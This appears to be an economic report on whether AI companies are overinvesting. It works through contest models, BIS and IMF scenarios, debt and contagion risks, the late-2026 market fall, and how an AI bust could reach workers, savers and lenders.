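Economists call it a contest when rivals all spend money to win a prize and the losers don't get theirs back. In the textbook version, equal firms compete for one prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend y can expect:

expected profit = prize × x ÷ (x + y) − x

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 billion and each spends $25 billion. Each has an even chance of winning, so it expects $50 billion from the prize and a profit of $25 billion. Neither can raise its expected profit by changing only its own spending. If one firm cuts its spending to $15 billion, its chance of winning falls to 37.5 percent and its expected profit to $22.5 billion. If it spends $35 billion, its chance rises to 58 percent, but its expected profit falls to $23.3 billion.

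With n firms, the same reasoning gives:

spending per firm = prize × (n − 1) ÷ n²

total spending = prize × (n − 1) ÷ n

| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $22 billion | $67 billion | $11 billion |
| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion | $4 billion |
| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion | $1 billion |

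Five firms together spend $80 billion competing for a prize that is no bigger than before. The winner ends up $84 billion ahead, and the other four lose $16 billion each. Each firm's bet was worth making, even though the losers may look reckless afterwards.

The two firms in the first example would both gain from spending less. If they agreed to spend $5 billion each, they would still have even chances, and each would expect a profit of $45 billion. But a firm that broke the agreement and spent $17 billion would win 77 percent of the time and expect a profit of about $60 billion. Its rival would respond, and spending would climb back to $25 billion each. Competition law also generally forbids rivals to make such agreements.

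If the firms spend all of this money on chips, the chipmaker sells $80 billion worth when five firms compete and $50 billion worth when two do. Nvidia therefore gains when more firms compete, whoever wins, which is one reason for it to fund the weaker ones.

### When investment enlarges the prize

Building more data centres can let AI companies serve more customers, so the total revenue they compete for isn't fixed. Suppose the industry's yearly revenue, in billions of dollars, is 20 times the square root of its total yearly investment. Each firm's revenue is proportional to the capacity it has built.

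| Who decides | Total investment | Industry revenue | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms acting as one | $100 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| Two rivals | $225 billion | $300 billion | $75 billion |
| Five rivals | $324 billion | $360 billion | $36 billion |

With five rivals, the last $1 billion of investment adds only about $0.56 billion to the industry's revenue. The firm that spends it still collects $1 billion, because it takes the other $0.44 billion from its competitors. *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (Stanford Economic Review, 2026) likewise attributes what it calls innovation "arms races" to firms not counting the profits they destroy at other firms.

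How far this goes depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices (the elasticity of demand). Suppose computing capacity rises by 10 percent. If demand is elastic, rents may need to fall by only 2 percent to fill the new capacity, and total revenue rises by about 8 percent. If demand is less elastic and rents have to fall by 8 percent, total revenue rises by only about 1 percent, and nearly all the revenue from the new capacity is revenue that other owners lose.

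*The AI investment race*, a July 2026 BIS working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models the AI boom as a contest in which firms compete for a few dominant positions and can fund their investment with debt and stakes in one another. Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates the model using company accounts and disclosed deals. Under assumptions the paper describes as conservative, firms invest around 1.5 times the amount that would be best for society, and around three times that amount where demand is less elastic.

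The five biggest spenders forecast $755 billion of investment for 2026, up from $381 billion in 2025. If the BIS ratios applied to the 2026 total, the efficient amount would be about $500 billion in the baseline and $250 billion with less elastic demand. In the baseline, the companies would be right to keep expanding but would be doing it too fast. With less elastic demand, they would already have invested too much in 2025. These estimates are rough because the ratios describe the whole build-out rather than these five companies.

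BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses a contest model by the same economist to show that the industry's surplus (revenue minus investment and debt payments) shrinks as competition pushes up investment. The model covers a range of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion in investment commitments between 2025 and 2030. The surplus can turn negative if AI disappoints, with productivity 50 percent lower and investors withdrawing part of their financing. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five big spenders alone will have invested about $2.2 trillion by the end of 2027.

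### Building early, with borrowed money

A company that is unsure about demand would normally wait. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will be worth $15 billion if demand is strong or $6 billion if it is weak, with even odds. Building now earns $0.5 billion on average. Waiting until demand is clear, and building only if it is strong, earns $2.5 billion on average.

Now suppose a rival will take half the customers if the company waits. The data centre would then be worth only $7.5 billion even with strong demand, so the company would gain nothing by waiting. It builds now and accepts an even chance of losing $4 billion. Its rival reasons the same way, and if demand is weak, both will have built data centres they would have skipped had they waited. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the rush to get a head start makes firms more vulnerable and a bust more likely.

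Debt can make the gamble more attractive. Say the company puts up $2 billion and borrows $8 billion. If demand is weak, it loses its $2 billion and the lender loses another $2 billion. A careful lender charges enough interest to cover that risk, so borrowing doesn't make the project more profitable. But if the lender is sure that demand will be strong and charges almost nothing for the risk, the company's average profit rises from $0.5 billion to about $1.5 billion, at the lender's expense. Borrowing also lets companies that could not pay for a data centre themselves keep competing.

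Circular stakes bring in still more money from suppliers who gain from the spending itself, but they are probably not the main cause of the race. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that circular arrangements could account for up to 15 percent of Nvidia's expected revenue by 2027, which would leave at least 85 percent coming from ordinary purchases. In the BIS model, circular stakes matter more for what happens when revenue falls short.

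### Selling servers nobody else can use

In the BIS model, firms that run short of money have to sell specialised equipment quickly, and the losses grow with their debt. Suppose an operator owns servers worth $1,000 million and owes $700 million, and its lender caps the loan at 70 percent of the servers' value. If the market price of servers falls by 10 percent, the servers are worth $900 million and the operator can owe at most $630 million, which is $70 million less than it owes.

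The operator has to sell $233 million of servers, about a quarter of what it owns, to eliminate the $70 million difference, because every sale reduces its collateral as well as its debt. If it had owed $400 million under a 40 percent limit, it would have had to sell only $67 million of servers.

Other operators with similar loans would be selling at the same time, so the price would fall again and force more sales. AI servers are useful mainly to other AI companies, which are likely to be short of money in the same months, whereas a bankrupt haulier's lorries can be sold to any other haulier or to a farm. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made this argument about specialised assets in 1992, and *The AI investment race* cites their work.

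The hyperscalers could limit the damage from a bust, since they have other businesses and could buy servers when nobody else can. Tom Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals, as happened with the railways. That prospect gives the strongest companies less reason to slow their investment, because they may end up owning what the others built.

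### How one failure spreads

Rungcharoenkitkul also maps the financial ties between AI companies as a network and finds that stress at one firm could spread through the network from one company to the next. The danger is greater when fewer firms account for most of the ties.

Suppose a cloud company has $40 billion of its own capital to absorb losses, and one AI lab owes it $50 billion. If the lab fails and pays nothing, the cloud company fails too, and the losses spread to its lenders and its chip supplier. If ten labs owed it $5 billion each, the total debt would be the same, but the failure of any one lab would cost the cloud company only $5 billion. It would survive, and the losses wouldn't spread.

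Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is close to dangerous, because OpenAI has promised to pay Oracle almost as much each year as Oracle now takes in from all its customers. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe the money it borrowed to build. Nvidia, by contrast, could cover its OpenAI guarantee out of profits, so a chain of failures would probably stop at Nvidia.

Spreading the debts over more labs protects a cloud company if one lab is badly managed, but protects it less if AI disappoints generally, because that would hurt all ten labs at once. In 2015 work on financial networks that the BIS paper cites, Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found that dense connections absorb small shocks but spread large ones.

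### Will a few firms win most of the market?

The contest depends on winners earning far more than losers. Derek Clark and Christian Riis (1996), whose work the BIS paper also cites, model contests with several winners. Winners are drawn at random, one at a time, and a firm's chance in each draw is its share of the spending by firms that haven't yet won. The table applies this model to five firms and a total prize of $100 billion, split equally among the winners.

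| Winners among five firms | Total spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | $80 billion |
| 2 | $68 billion |
| 3 | $52 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion |
| 5 | 0 |

Firms have a reason to race only if some can win a larger share than others. The AI market has at least three strong labs, and the leader changes over time. Anthropic's revenue was well below OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2025 and 70 percent above it a year later.

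Cheap models make a lasting monopoly look less likely. Open models have consistently caught up with the best ones within months, according to *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs. Dean Baker (2026) reports in *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28* that Chinese companies typically charge less than a fifth of what American companies charge for using their models. Sweet (2026) reports in *Who’ll win AI race?* that Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas.

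There is some evidence on the other side. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) think the most likely outcome is that businesses find it too costly to switch suppliers, so today's leaders stay dominant even when better alternatives appear. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have modelled conditions under which falling behind in AI becomes practically permanent, though they compare rival blocs of countries, not companies.

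Firms' spending depends more on what they believe than on who proves right. If five firms expect one winner and a prize of $100 billion, they together spend $80 billion. If low-cost competitors then cut the prize to $60 billion, the five have lost $20 billion between them. Strong competition would therefore weaken the case that AI companies are overinvesting only if their managers expected it and held back. Their spending plans show little sign of that. Stanford Economic Review suggests that low-cost rivals such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek could even make the leaders race harder for fear of dropping out.

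The competition could also last through a downturn. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that Western companies build when investors are confident, while Chinese companies have state support and can keep prices low even after investors lose confidence. American companies would then be cutting back when competition was toughest.

### What customers gain

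Investment that reduces the industry's profit can still be good for everyone else. In the earlier square-root example, five rivals invested $324 billion and earned a combined profit of $36 billion, compared with $100 billion if they had acted as one firm. But customers gain when capacity is plentiful and prices fall. If the demand in that example reflects what the computing is worth to customers, its total value to them is twice what they pay.

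| Who decides | Total investment | Value to customers | Value minus investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms acting as one | $100 billion | $400 billion | $300 billion |
| Two rivals | $225 billion | $600 billion | $375 billion |
| Five rivals | $324 billion | $720 billion | $396 billion |
| Best for society | $400 billion | $800 billion | $400 billion |

Here the race ruins the industry's profits and yet produces nearly the best result for society. Five rivals actually invest slightly too little.

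The most serious objection to any estimate of overinvestment is that nobody can yet measure the social returns to investment well. Rungcharoenkitkul compares investment with those returns, not just with the firms' profits. To bring the baseline ratio of actual to efficient investment down from 1.5 to 1, benefits missing from the estimate would have to raise the efficient amount by half. With less elastic demand, they would have to triple it. An increase of half is quite possible if AI speeds up science, but a tripling would be surprising.

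Earlier booms left useful infrastructure behind. The fibre-optic cables of the dotcom boom later carried broadband, and servers that seemed excessive in 2001 had become essential by 2005 (Taipei Times, 2026). AI chips are less likely to stay useful because they age faster than cables, although many have outlasted the useful life of one to three years given in Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*. Kshirsagar and Chen conclude that leftover chips would not help new companies enter the market as cheap telecom networks did after 2001. Buildings and power connections will last longer but account for less of the cost.

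Firms may also duplicate some of each other's capacity. Five labs that each train a similar model use five times as many chips as one lab would, but customers gain much less than five times as much. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), the effect on the economy depends on whether the investment adds productive equipment or duplicates what other firms have.

### Overinvestment with every chip in use

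A race between firms can waste money even when every chip is in use, so the shortage of computing in late 2026 does not rule out overinvestment. Part of the shortage comes from labs training models that compete with one another, and that part would disappear if the labs all slowed down together.

According to the BIS, the shortage can also make overinvestment worse because firms respond by ordering capacity years ahead. Suppose five companies each expect to win a third of a market that needs 100,000 racks of chips. Together they order about 167,000. Until factories fill those orders, every company sees a shortage and has a reason to order more.

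*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, which follows how a new technology spreads between people. In a growing market, demand recovers quickly from each setback, which firms take as a sign of limitless opportunity. They then build too much, which makes both booms and busts larger.

The shortage does show that the investment is earning money now. It is also evidence against the higher BIS estimate, because a market with three times too much capacity would normally have falling rents and idle equipment. It is much weaker evidence against the baseline, because growth this fast could easily hide an excess of 50 percent, and many of the data centres that firms have ordered won't open for years.

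### Why only strong productivity can keep the boom going

Rungcharoenkitkul concludes that the boom can last only if AI turns out to be very productive, and that a larger boom ends in a deeper bust. The AI race is on course to surpass the canal, railway and dotcom booms, according to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*.

In the textbook contest, firms competing for a prize spend more in total as more of them enter. Two firms competing for an expected $100 billion together spend $50 billion, so as a group they lose money only if the prize turns out to be less than half its expected size. Five firms together spend $80 billion, so they lose money if the prize falls short by more than 20 percent. Each additional competitor reduces the margin for error, even though the technology is just as good.

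AI can therefore benefit the economy without earning its suppliers enough. An extra 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year, the middle of the OECD's range, would be a welcome gain for most countries, but it would probably not bring the suppliers the revenue they need by 2030. In that case, a bust would remove the spending that held up growth in 2025 and 2026, and the productivity gain would be too small to replace it quickly.

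Strong productivity gains would protect the economy because firms would keep building and their customers would produce more, but the gains have to arrive before investors lose patience. Chia Der Jiun, head of Singapore's central bank, said the race could wind down if somebody wins it, or if investors stop believing in it and charge more for financing, TechNode Global reported. Gains from earlier technologies took a decade or more to appear in measured productivity, a pattern known as the J-curve, while OpenAI has enough money for about three years.

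## How would an AI bust reach the rest of the economy?

An AI bust would hurt other businesses in three ways. AI companies would cancel orders, so builders and chip factories would earn less. Shareholders would feel poorer and spend less. Lenders would take losses and lend more cautiously, even to borrowers that have nothing to do with AI. Rough estimates suggest that cancelled orders and lost share wealth would slow the US economy a good deal without necessarily tipping it into recession. The effect of more cautious lending is much harder to estimate, and it would probably decide how bad the bust became.

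### Cancelled orders

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle forecast $755 billion of investment for 2026. If they cut that by a third in 2027, they would spend about $250 billion less, equal to 0.8 percent of US output. If 60 percent of that money would have gone to imported servers, US output would fall by only $100 billion, or 0.3 percent, and foreign suppliers would lose the other $150 billion in sales. The loss is larger compared with what the companies were likely to spend in 2027, which Wachter and Wachter estimate at $1,090 billion. Against that estimate, the same cut to about $500 billion would leave US output about 0.75 percent lower than it would have been.

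The fall would probably take a year or more, because the companies have signed purchase contracts and would finish many half-built sites. That would protect their suppliers for a while but leave the companies paying for capacity they no longer want.

Contractors have less protection. *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the BIS's annual report, singles out the engineering and construction firms that build data centres. They are financially weaker than the hyperscalers, and many have borrowed. If a data centre is cancelled, a contractor that has hired 500 electricians and bought cranes on credit has to find another project quickly or start missing payments.

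Asian exporters would lose the most relative to the size of their economies. South Korea's exports reached a record $121.64 billion in November 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and chips accounted for much of the increase, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says that the export boom has hidden weak consumption in several Asian economies. Consumer spending in those countries would therefore do little to offset lost exports.

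### Three cents on the dollar

When shares fall, their owners spend less, but only by a small fraction of what they have lost. A common rule of thumb is 3 cents a year for each dollar:

fall in yearly spending = loss in share values × spending cut per dollar lost

A loss of $10 trillion would therefore reduce spending by about $300 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of US output, which is a little over $31 trillion.

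A loss of that size would not take a historic crash. American shares were worth 226 percent of US output in January 2026, compared with 132 percent in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). That is about $70 trillion, so a 14 percent fall would wipe out $10 trillion. Relative to output, the same percentage fall would now destroy 1.7 times as much wealth as in 2001.

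The 3 cents is the weakest number in the calculation. RSM estimates that a $7 trillion rise in share values added about 0.3 percent to GDP, including knock-on effects, which is only about 1.3 cents per dollar.

| Loss in share values | Cut in spending at 1.3 cents, % of US output | Cut in spending at 3 cents, % of US output |
|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| $10 trillion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
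| $20 trillion | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| $30 trillion | 1.3% | 2.9% |

The table's estimates could be too high or too low. Foreigners own some American shares, and Americans import some of what they consume, so US output would fall by less than the table implies. But the 3-cent column leaves out knock-on effects. For example, when a couple puts off a new kitchen, the fitter also has less to spend. BIS economists expect share prices to affect spending more than in the past because US households' shareholdings have more than doubled relative to their income since 2010.

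Very little of this would reach Europe directly. Economists at the ECB estimated in August 2026 that European households hold about €440 billion of American technology shares, as reported in TechSpot's *European Central Bank warns AI bubble burst could trigger systemic fallout*. If those shares fell by 30 percent, households would lose €132 billion and, at 3 cents per euro, spend about €4 billion less, compared with euro area output of around €16 trillion. The ECB's economists worry more that European share prices usually follow American ones down, and that insurers and pension funds own shares in the same technology companies.

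### When lenders pull back

A loss does more damage when it falls on a bank than on a shareholder, because the bank may have to lend less to other borrowers. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of its own capital and regulators require capital worth at least 10 percent of its loans, so it can lend up to $100 billion. If it loses $1 billion on data-centre loans, it can lend only $90 billion unless it raises new capital. Most banks hold more capital than the minimum, so a small loss doesn't force them to lend less. The larger risk is that many banks reach the limit at the same time.

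Falling share prices also make loans more expensive for companies that have no connection with AI. BIS economists explain that a drop in a company's value brings it closer to bankruptcy. If a chain of dental clinics is worth $100 million and owes $70 million, its value exceeds its debts by $30 million. A 20 percent fall in its value reduces that margin to $10 million, and a careful lender would charge more or refuse to renew the loan. When shares fall, interest rates on risky companies' bonds do tend to rise relative to those on government bonds. Large falls in shares and risky companies' bonds at the same time are rare, but they happened in 2008 and in March 2020.

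A shortage of loans would most likely begin with private credit funds. Direct lending funds, which lend mainly to small and middle-sized companies, have quadrupled their lending to the AI and information technology sectors in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. A $10 billion fund with that share would hold $1.5 billion in such loans. If a fifth of those borrowers defaulted and the fund recovered half of what they owed, it would lose $150 million, or 1.5 percent of its value, which it could easily absorb. But if worried investors asked for a tenth of their money back, the fund would need $1 billion in cash and would probably stop making new loans. Some of the borrowers are ordinary software companies, which could gain from an AI bust if it weakened a new competitor.

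Many of the funds have also promised to lend to companies on request, which puts another demand on their cash when other credit dries up, as Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) point out in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, their summary of the IMF's October stability report. Vamvakidis and Wu also reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. That debt would lose value if one of the funded companies ran into trouble.

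Banks have been lending more to these funds. US banks' loans to financial firms outside banking grew 18 percent in 2026, and their exposure to private equity and private credit grew 30 percent, according to IMF findings reported in World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the IMF report at length. The IMF itself was less alarmed, saying these exposures did not look dangerous on their own but could cause sizeable losses under severe stress.

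Officials disagree about how fast this would happen. Zhang Tao, who represents the BIS in Asia, has said that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because so much of the money comes through hedge funds and private credit, which regulators watch less closely (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). He is right about prices, which can halve in weeks. Defaults usually come later, because most of the AI debt does not fall due for years and the borrowers have cash to keep paying for a while.

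### What the official scenarios say

The IMF published three scenarios for AI with its October 2026 forecasts. In one, companies adopt AI widely and the world economy grows strongly with modest inflation. In another, AI works but chipmakers cannot keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before productivity improves. In the worst, AI or its suppliers' profits disappoint, American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is then up to 1.3 percentage points lower, 凤凰网 reports. The IMF stressed that this scenario is not a forecast, and did not say which of the three was most likely. It added that an AI system running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI, could also destroy investors' confidence, so a bust could happen even if the technology is powerful.

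If world growth in 2028 would otherwise have been 3.4 percent, the IMF's forecast for 2027, the bust would cut it to about 2.1 percent. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the lost 1.3 points are worth around $1.6 trillion.

| Published | Source | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | IMF | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | World growth 0.4 points lower |
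| October 2026 | IMF | AI disappoints, investment falls and shares plunge | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| October 2026 | IMF | Adverse stress test of banks | Banks with 22% of global bank assets fall below capital limits |
| December 2026 | OECD | Energy prices stay high and AI shares fall | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |

The scenarios differ in severity, so the rise from 0.4 to 1.3 points does not mean that the danger has tripled in a year. Economists at the IMF have become more worried, though. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a bust was possible but a systemic crisis unlikely, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. In April the IMF (2026) still judged that slower AI investment would have only a modest effect on financial stability. By October its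 stability report listed an AI-driven market fall among the three main risks, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks.

The IMF's economists found that the world's banks as a whole would withstand the adverse scenario. But banks holding 22 percent of assets would end up short of capital, up from 18 percent a year earlier. By the arithmetic above, those banks would have to lend less.

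BIS economists rely on history rather than an estimate of lost output. They cite the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom. All four began with a real technological advance and ended with falling investment and a recession. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a list of famous manias leaves out booms that faded quietly. The recessions also varied widely in severity. The one after the dotcom boom was shallow, while the one after the 1920s became the Great Depression, of which electrification was at most a partial cause.

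Other central banks have mostly issued warnings without numbers. In an August analysis, the ECB concluded from past technological revolutions that a correction was likely. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the danger of it spreading to Britain was material. In its November stability report, the Fed described the banking system as sound, but minutes published that month show that members of its rate-setting committee had raised the risk of an AI bubble, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

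### The fall after 6 October 2026

Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent from their record on 6 October 2026 to 20 November, cutting the company's value by more than $2.5 trillion. By 20 November, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen 11.6 percent, and the Nasdaq Composite, which includes more technology shares, had fallen 17.9 percent. These figures come from *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

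Several things set it off. By mid-October investors were worried about borrowing costs and about whether AI labs could make money. Chip shares and CoreWeave's bonds fell, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed stock market listings, blaming volatile prices. In early November American voters backed local limits on data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then lost his job after a scandal over an affair. Politicians were already asking how Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China. On 20 November Reuters reported that US regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting.

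Anthropic went public in the middle of this, on 19 November. It sold its shares at $83, and they reached $115.10 soon after trading began. The next day they fell 8.5 percent to $88.91. That was still 7 percent above the issue price, but anyone who had bought at the peak had lost 23 percent. Anthropic lost no cash, because it had already collected $83 a share. A lower share price matters to the company mainly if it needs to sell more shares or wants to pay staff with them.

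The market then recovered about half of its losses. Huang's surprise return to Nvidia was one of the main reasons, according to AP. On 1 December the S&P 500 was 5.3 percent below its record and Nvidia was about 34 percent below its own. Anthropic's shares were still volatile that day, falling by more than 4 percent and then rising by more than 5 percent. On 4 December, after news that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, Nvidia was down 8.1 percent and the S&P 500 was down 1.5 percent an hour before the market closed, according to AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). That erased the index's gain for the week and left it more than 6 percent below its record.

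Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of how investors feel about AI as a whole, because part of its fall came from the scandal and the investigations. The company had just reported strong results and raised its forecast for 2027. The Nasdaq's fall of almost 18 percent is a better measure.

### How far the damage spread

At the low point in November, an 11.6 percent fall across a $70 trillion market would have meant a loss of about $8 trillion. If spending falls by 3 cents for each dollar lost, a lasting loss of that size would cut it by $240 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of US output. By 1 December the loss had shrunk to under $4 trillion, which would reduce the cut to about $110 billion. Many shareholders were still richer than a year before, because the earlier $7 trillion gain was larger than the remaining loss.

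That fits what happened in 2025, when the S&P 500 fell 19 percent after President Trump announced his tariffs. The market recovered within months and no recession followed. A fall seems to reduce spending mostly when people come to believe it is permanent.

Consumers showed few signs of strain. In early December the cosmetics chain Ulta Beauty and the grocer Kroger both raised their profit forecasts, and a University of Michigan survey found consumer sentiment still improving after its slump over fuel prices. On 4 December more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, even though the index was down, which suggests investors still saw the problem as limited to technology companies.

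The effect on jobs is less clear. US employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. That could be an early sign of trouble, but a single month's figure is unreliable, and firms rarely cut staff within weeks of a fall in share prices. High interest rates and fuel costs were also holding employers back. Figures published three days earlier had shown more job openings at the end of October than economists expected.

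Credit tightened for the weaker AI companies. CoreWeave's bonds lost value, and OpenAI was struggling to finish a $20 billion funding round. Lenders do not seem to have pulled back from other businesses in the same way. The ten-year government bond yield, which influences mortgage rates, was about 5 percent in early December, but oil prices and strong economic data explain its recent rises better than AI does.

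Nobody has yet seen how the economy responds when AI companies stop ordering. In the autumn of 2026, share prices fell for less than two months and the orders continued. South Korea's exports, as the November record shows, were still climbing while Nvidia's shares were halving.

### The case for a contained bust

Simple arithmetic supports the view that the United States could get through a bust without a recession. The IMF expects the US economy to grow 2.3 percent in 2027. A $10 trillion fall in share values would take off about 1 percentage point, and the cut in AI investment another 0.3 to 0.75 points, leaving growth between 0.5 and 1 percent. Growth might be a little higher than that because, as Kurtenbach reported, the IMF already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so its forecast includes part of the investment loss. With a $20 trillion loss, growth would be about zero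 or slightly negative.

The largest borrowers could also keep paying their lenders. Atsi Sheth, Moody's chief credit officer, says that the big hyperscalers entered this cycle with plenty of cash.

The writer Matthew Yglesias argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that without data centres, other projects would have used the workers and materials. He therefore objects to people who subtract data centres' large contribution from recent growth and conclude that growth would otherwise have been dismal.

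An AI bust would reach the rest of the economy through prices. When data-centre builders stop competing for electricians, copper and loans, all three get cheaper. A housing developer who shelved a block of flats because wiring cost too much and the mortgage rate was 7 percent might then go ahead. A small example came on 4 December, when a weak jobs report made a steep rise in interest rates less likely. The ten-year bond yield fell from 5.07 to 5.01 percent, and shares in the homebuilders Lennar and D.R. Horton rose by 1 to 2 percent.

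The argument is strong over several years and for resources that can move. An electrician can switch to housing in weeks, but a chip factory in Taiwan cannot start making anything else, and a half-built data centre in rural Louisiana will not become flats. The argument also applies better to a slow decline than to a sudden stop, because developers need months to get permits and financing. If spending falls everywhere at once, a developer may not build even when electricians are cheap, because she doubts anyone will buy the flats.

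The AI boom is also no longer clearly smaller than the dotcom boom, which weakens one of the older reasons for calm. In October 2025 Gourinchas noted that AI investment had risen by less than 0.4 percent of US GDP since 2022, against 1.2 percent in the dotcom boom between 1995 and 2000. But total investment by the five biggest spenders is forecast to rise from about 0.6 percent of GDP in 2022 to about 2.4 percent in 2026, an increase of 1.8 points. The comparison is loose because the newer figure includes warehouses and foreign sites. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, more than it spent at the height of the railway, electricity or internet build-outs.

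### A bust during an oil shock

Workers and materials freed by an AI bust find new uses most easily when interest rates fall. In an ordinary bust, rates would fall because weak demand lowers inflation and the central bank can cut. But if oil is scarce at the same time, prices keep rising while people lose work, which makes it harder for the central bank to cut. Property developers who might hire laid-off electricians then face expensive loans as well as nervous buyers, so the electricians wait longer for a job.

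The United States was close to that position in early December 2026. Investors expected the Fed to raise rates within days, and the minutes of its previous meeting showed that some officials had floated a rise of half a point, twice the usual size. Consumers expected 3.5 percent inflation over the next year. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that governments also had less room to help, because their debts were high and borrowing had become more expensive.

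An oil shock also makes a bust more likely, because the higher interest rates that follow could end a boom that depends on debt, as Lichtenberg notes in summarising the BIS report. The conditions that would contain a bust are therefore least likely to hold when one is most likely to begin.

Damage to lenders would also block the recovery. Even if the Fed cut its rate to zero, a bank short of capital could not make many new loans, and a private credit fund facing withdrawals would not want to. The recession was mild in 2001, when losses fell mainly on shareholders, and severe in 2008, when they fell on banks. AI losses would probably fall between these cases, since shareholders bear most of the risk but bondholders, insurers and private credit funds have lately taken on some of it.

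When oil prices jumped on 1 December 2026, the ten-year bond yield rose to 5.05 percent. AI shares were recovering that day, but shares in the homebuilders Lennar and PulteGroup fell 1.9 percent and 1.6 percent. The outlook also worsened for homebuilding as a whole, the industry best able to hire workers who leave data-centre sites.

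## What would a bust cost workers and savers?

Losing a job would cost most American households far more than a fall in share prices, because most of them own few shares. The richest tenth of households would bear most of the losses on shares. People near retirement are exposed to both job losses and falling share prices, since they tend to have more savings, less time to wait for prices to recover and more trouble finding new work.

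### Jobs that depend on the boom

On 1 December 2026, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that data-centre work had raised US construction employment 319,000 above its trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Their June estimate was 212,000, which implies about 18,000 extra jobs a month since then. The total is only about 0.2 percent of US jobs, but it matters a great deal in some trades and small towns.

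Construction jobs at a data centre end when it is finished. As an illustration, a site might employ 2,000 electricians, pipefitters and welders for two years and then need 150 permanent staff. Builders have to keep starting new data centres to keep the same number of people at work, so a bust would cut construction jobs even if every half-built site opened.

The US jobs report for November 2026 shows how much hiring relied on the AI build-out. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, and the Labor Department took 78,000 off its earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Construction gained 8,000 jobs and manufacturing 13,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Specialised contractors, such as electricians and plumbers, gained 8,800 jobs on non-residential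 buildings alone, so the rest of construction shrank slightly. Makers of metal products, computers and electronics accounted for half of the manufacturing gain. Some of this work is unrelated to AI, because the same contractors also fit out hospitals and offices.

A bust would hit builders before the factories that make chips and equipment, which would still have existing orders to fill. After the dotcom boom, US employment in computer and electronics manufacturing fell from about 1.8 million in 2000 to 1.3 million in 2004. Some of those jobs moved to Asia and would probably have done so without a bust.

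Jobs at AI labs, cloud companies and start-ups are harder to count, because nobody tracks which programmers are paid out of revenue and which out of investors' money. Start-ups would probably cut staff first, since they have no older business to support them. Their employees often receive part of their pay in shares, so they could lose their jobs and much of their savings at the same time.

The largest group to lose jobs in a bust may be people who have never worked in technology. If November's fall in share prices had lasted, Americans might have spent $100 billion to $240 billion less a year. An average US job produces a little under $200,000 of output a year, so spending on that scale supports roughly 500,000 to 1.2 million jobs, many of them in restaurants, hotels, shops and home improvement. This overstates the likely job losses, because some of the spending goes on imports and employers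 usually cut hours before they cut staff.

Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November, the biggest fall among the industries Rainey lists. It is too early to blame share prices, since high fuel costs also keep people from travelling and eating out.

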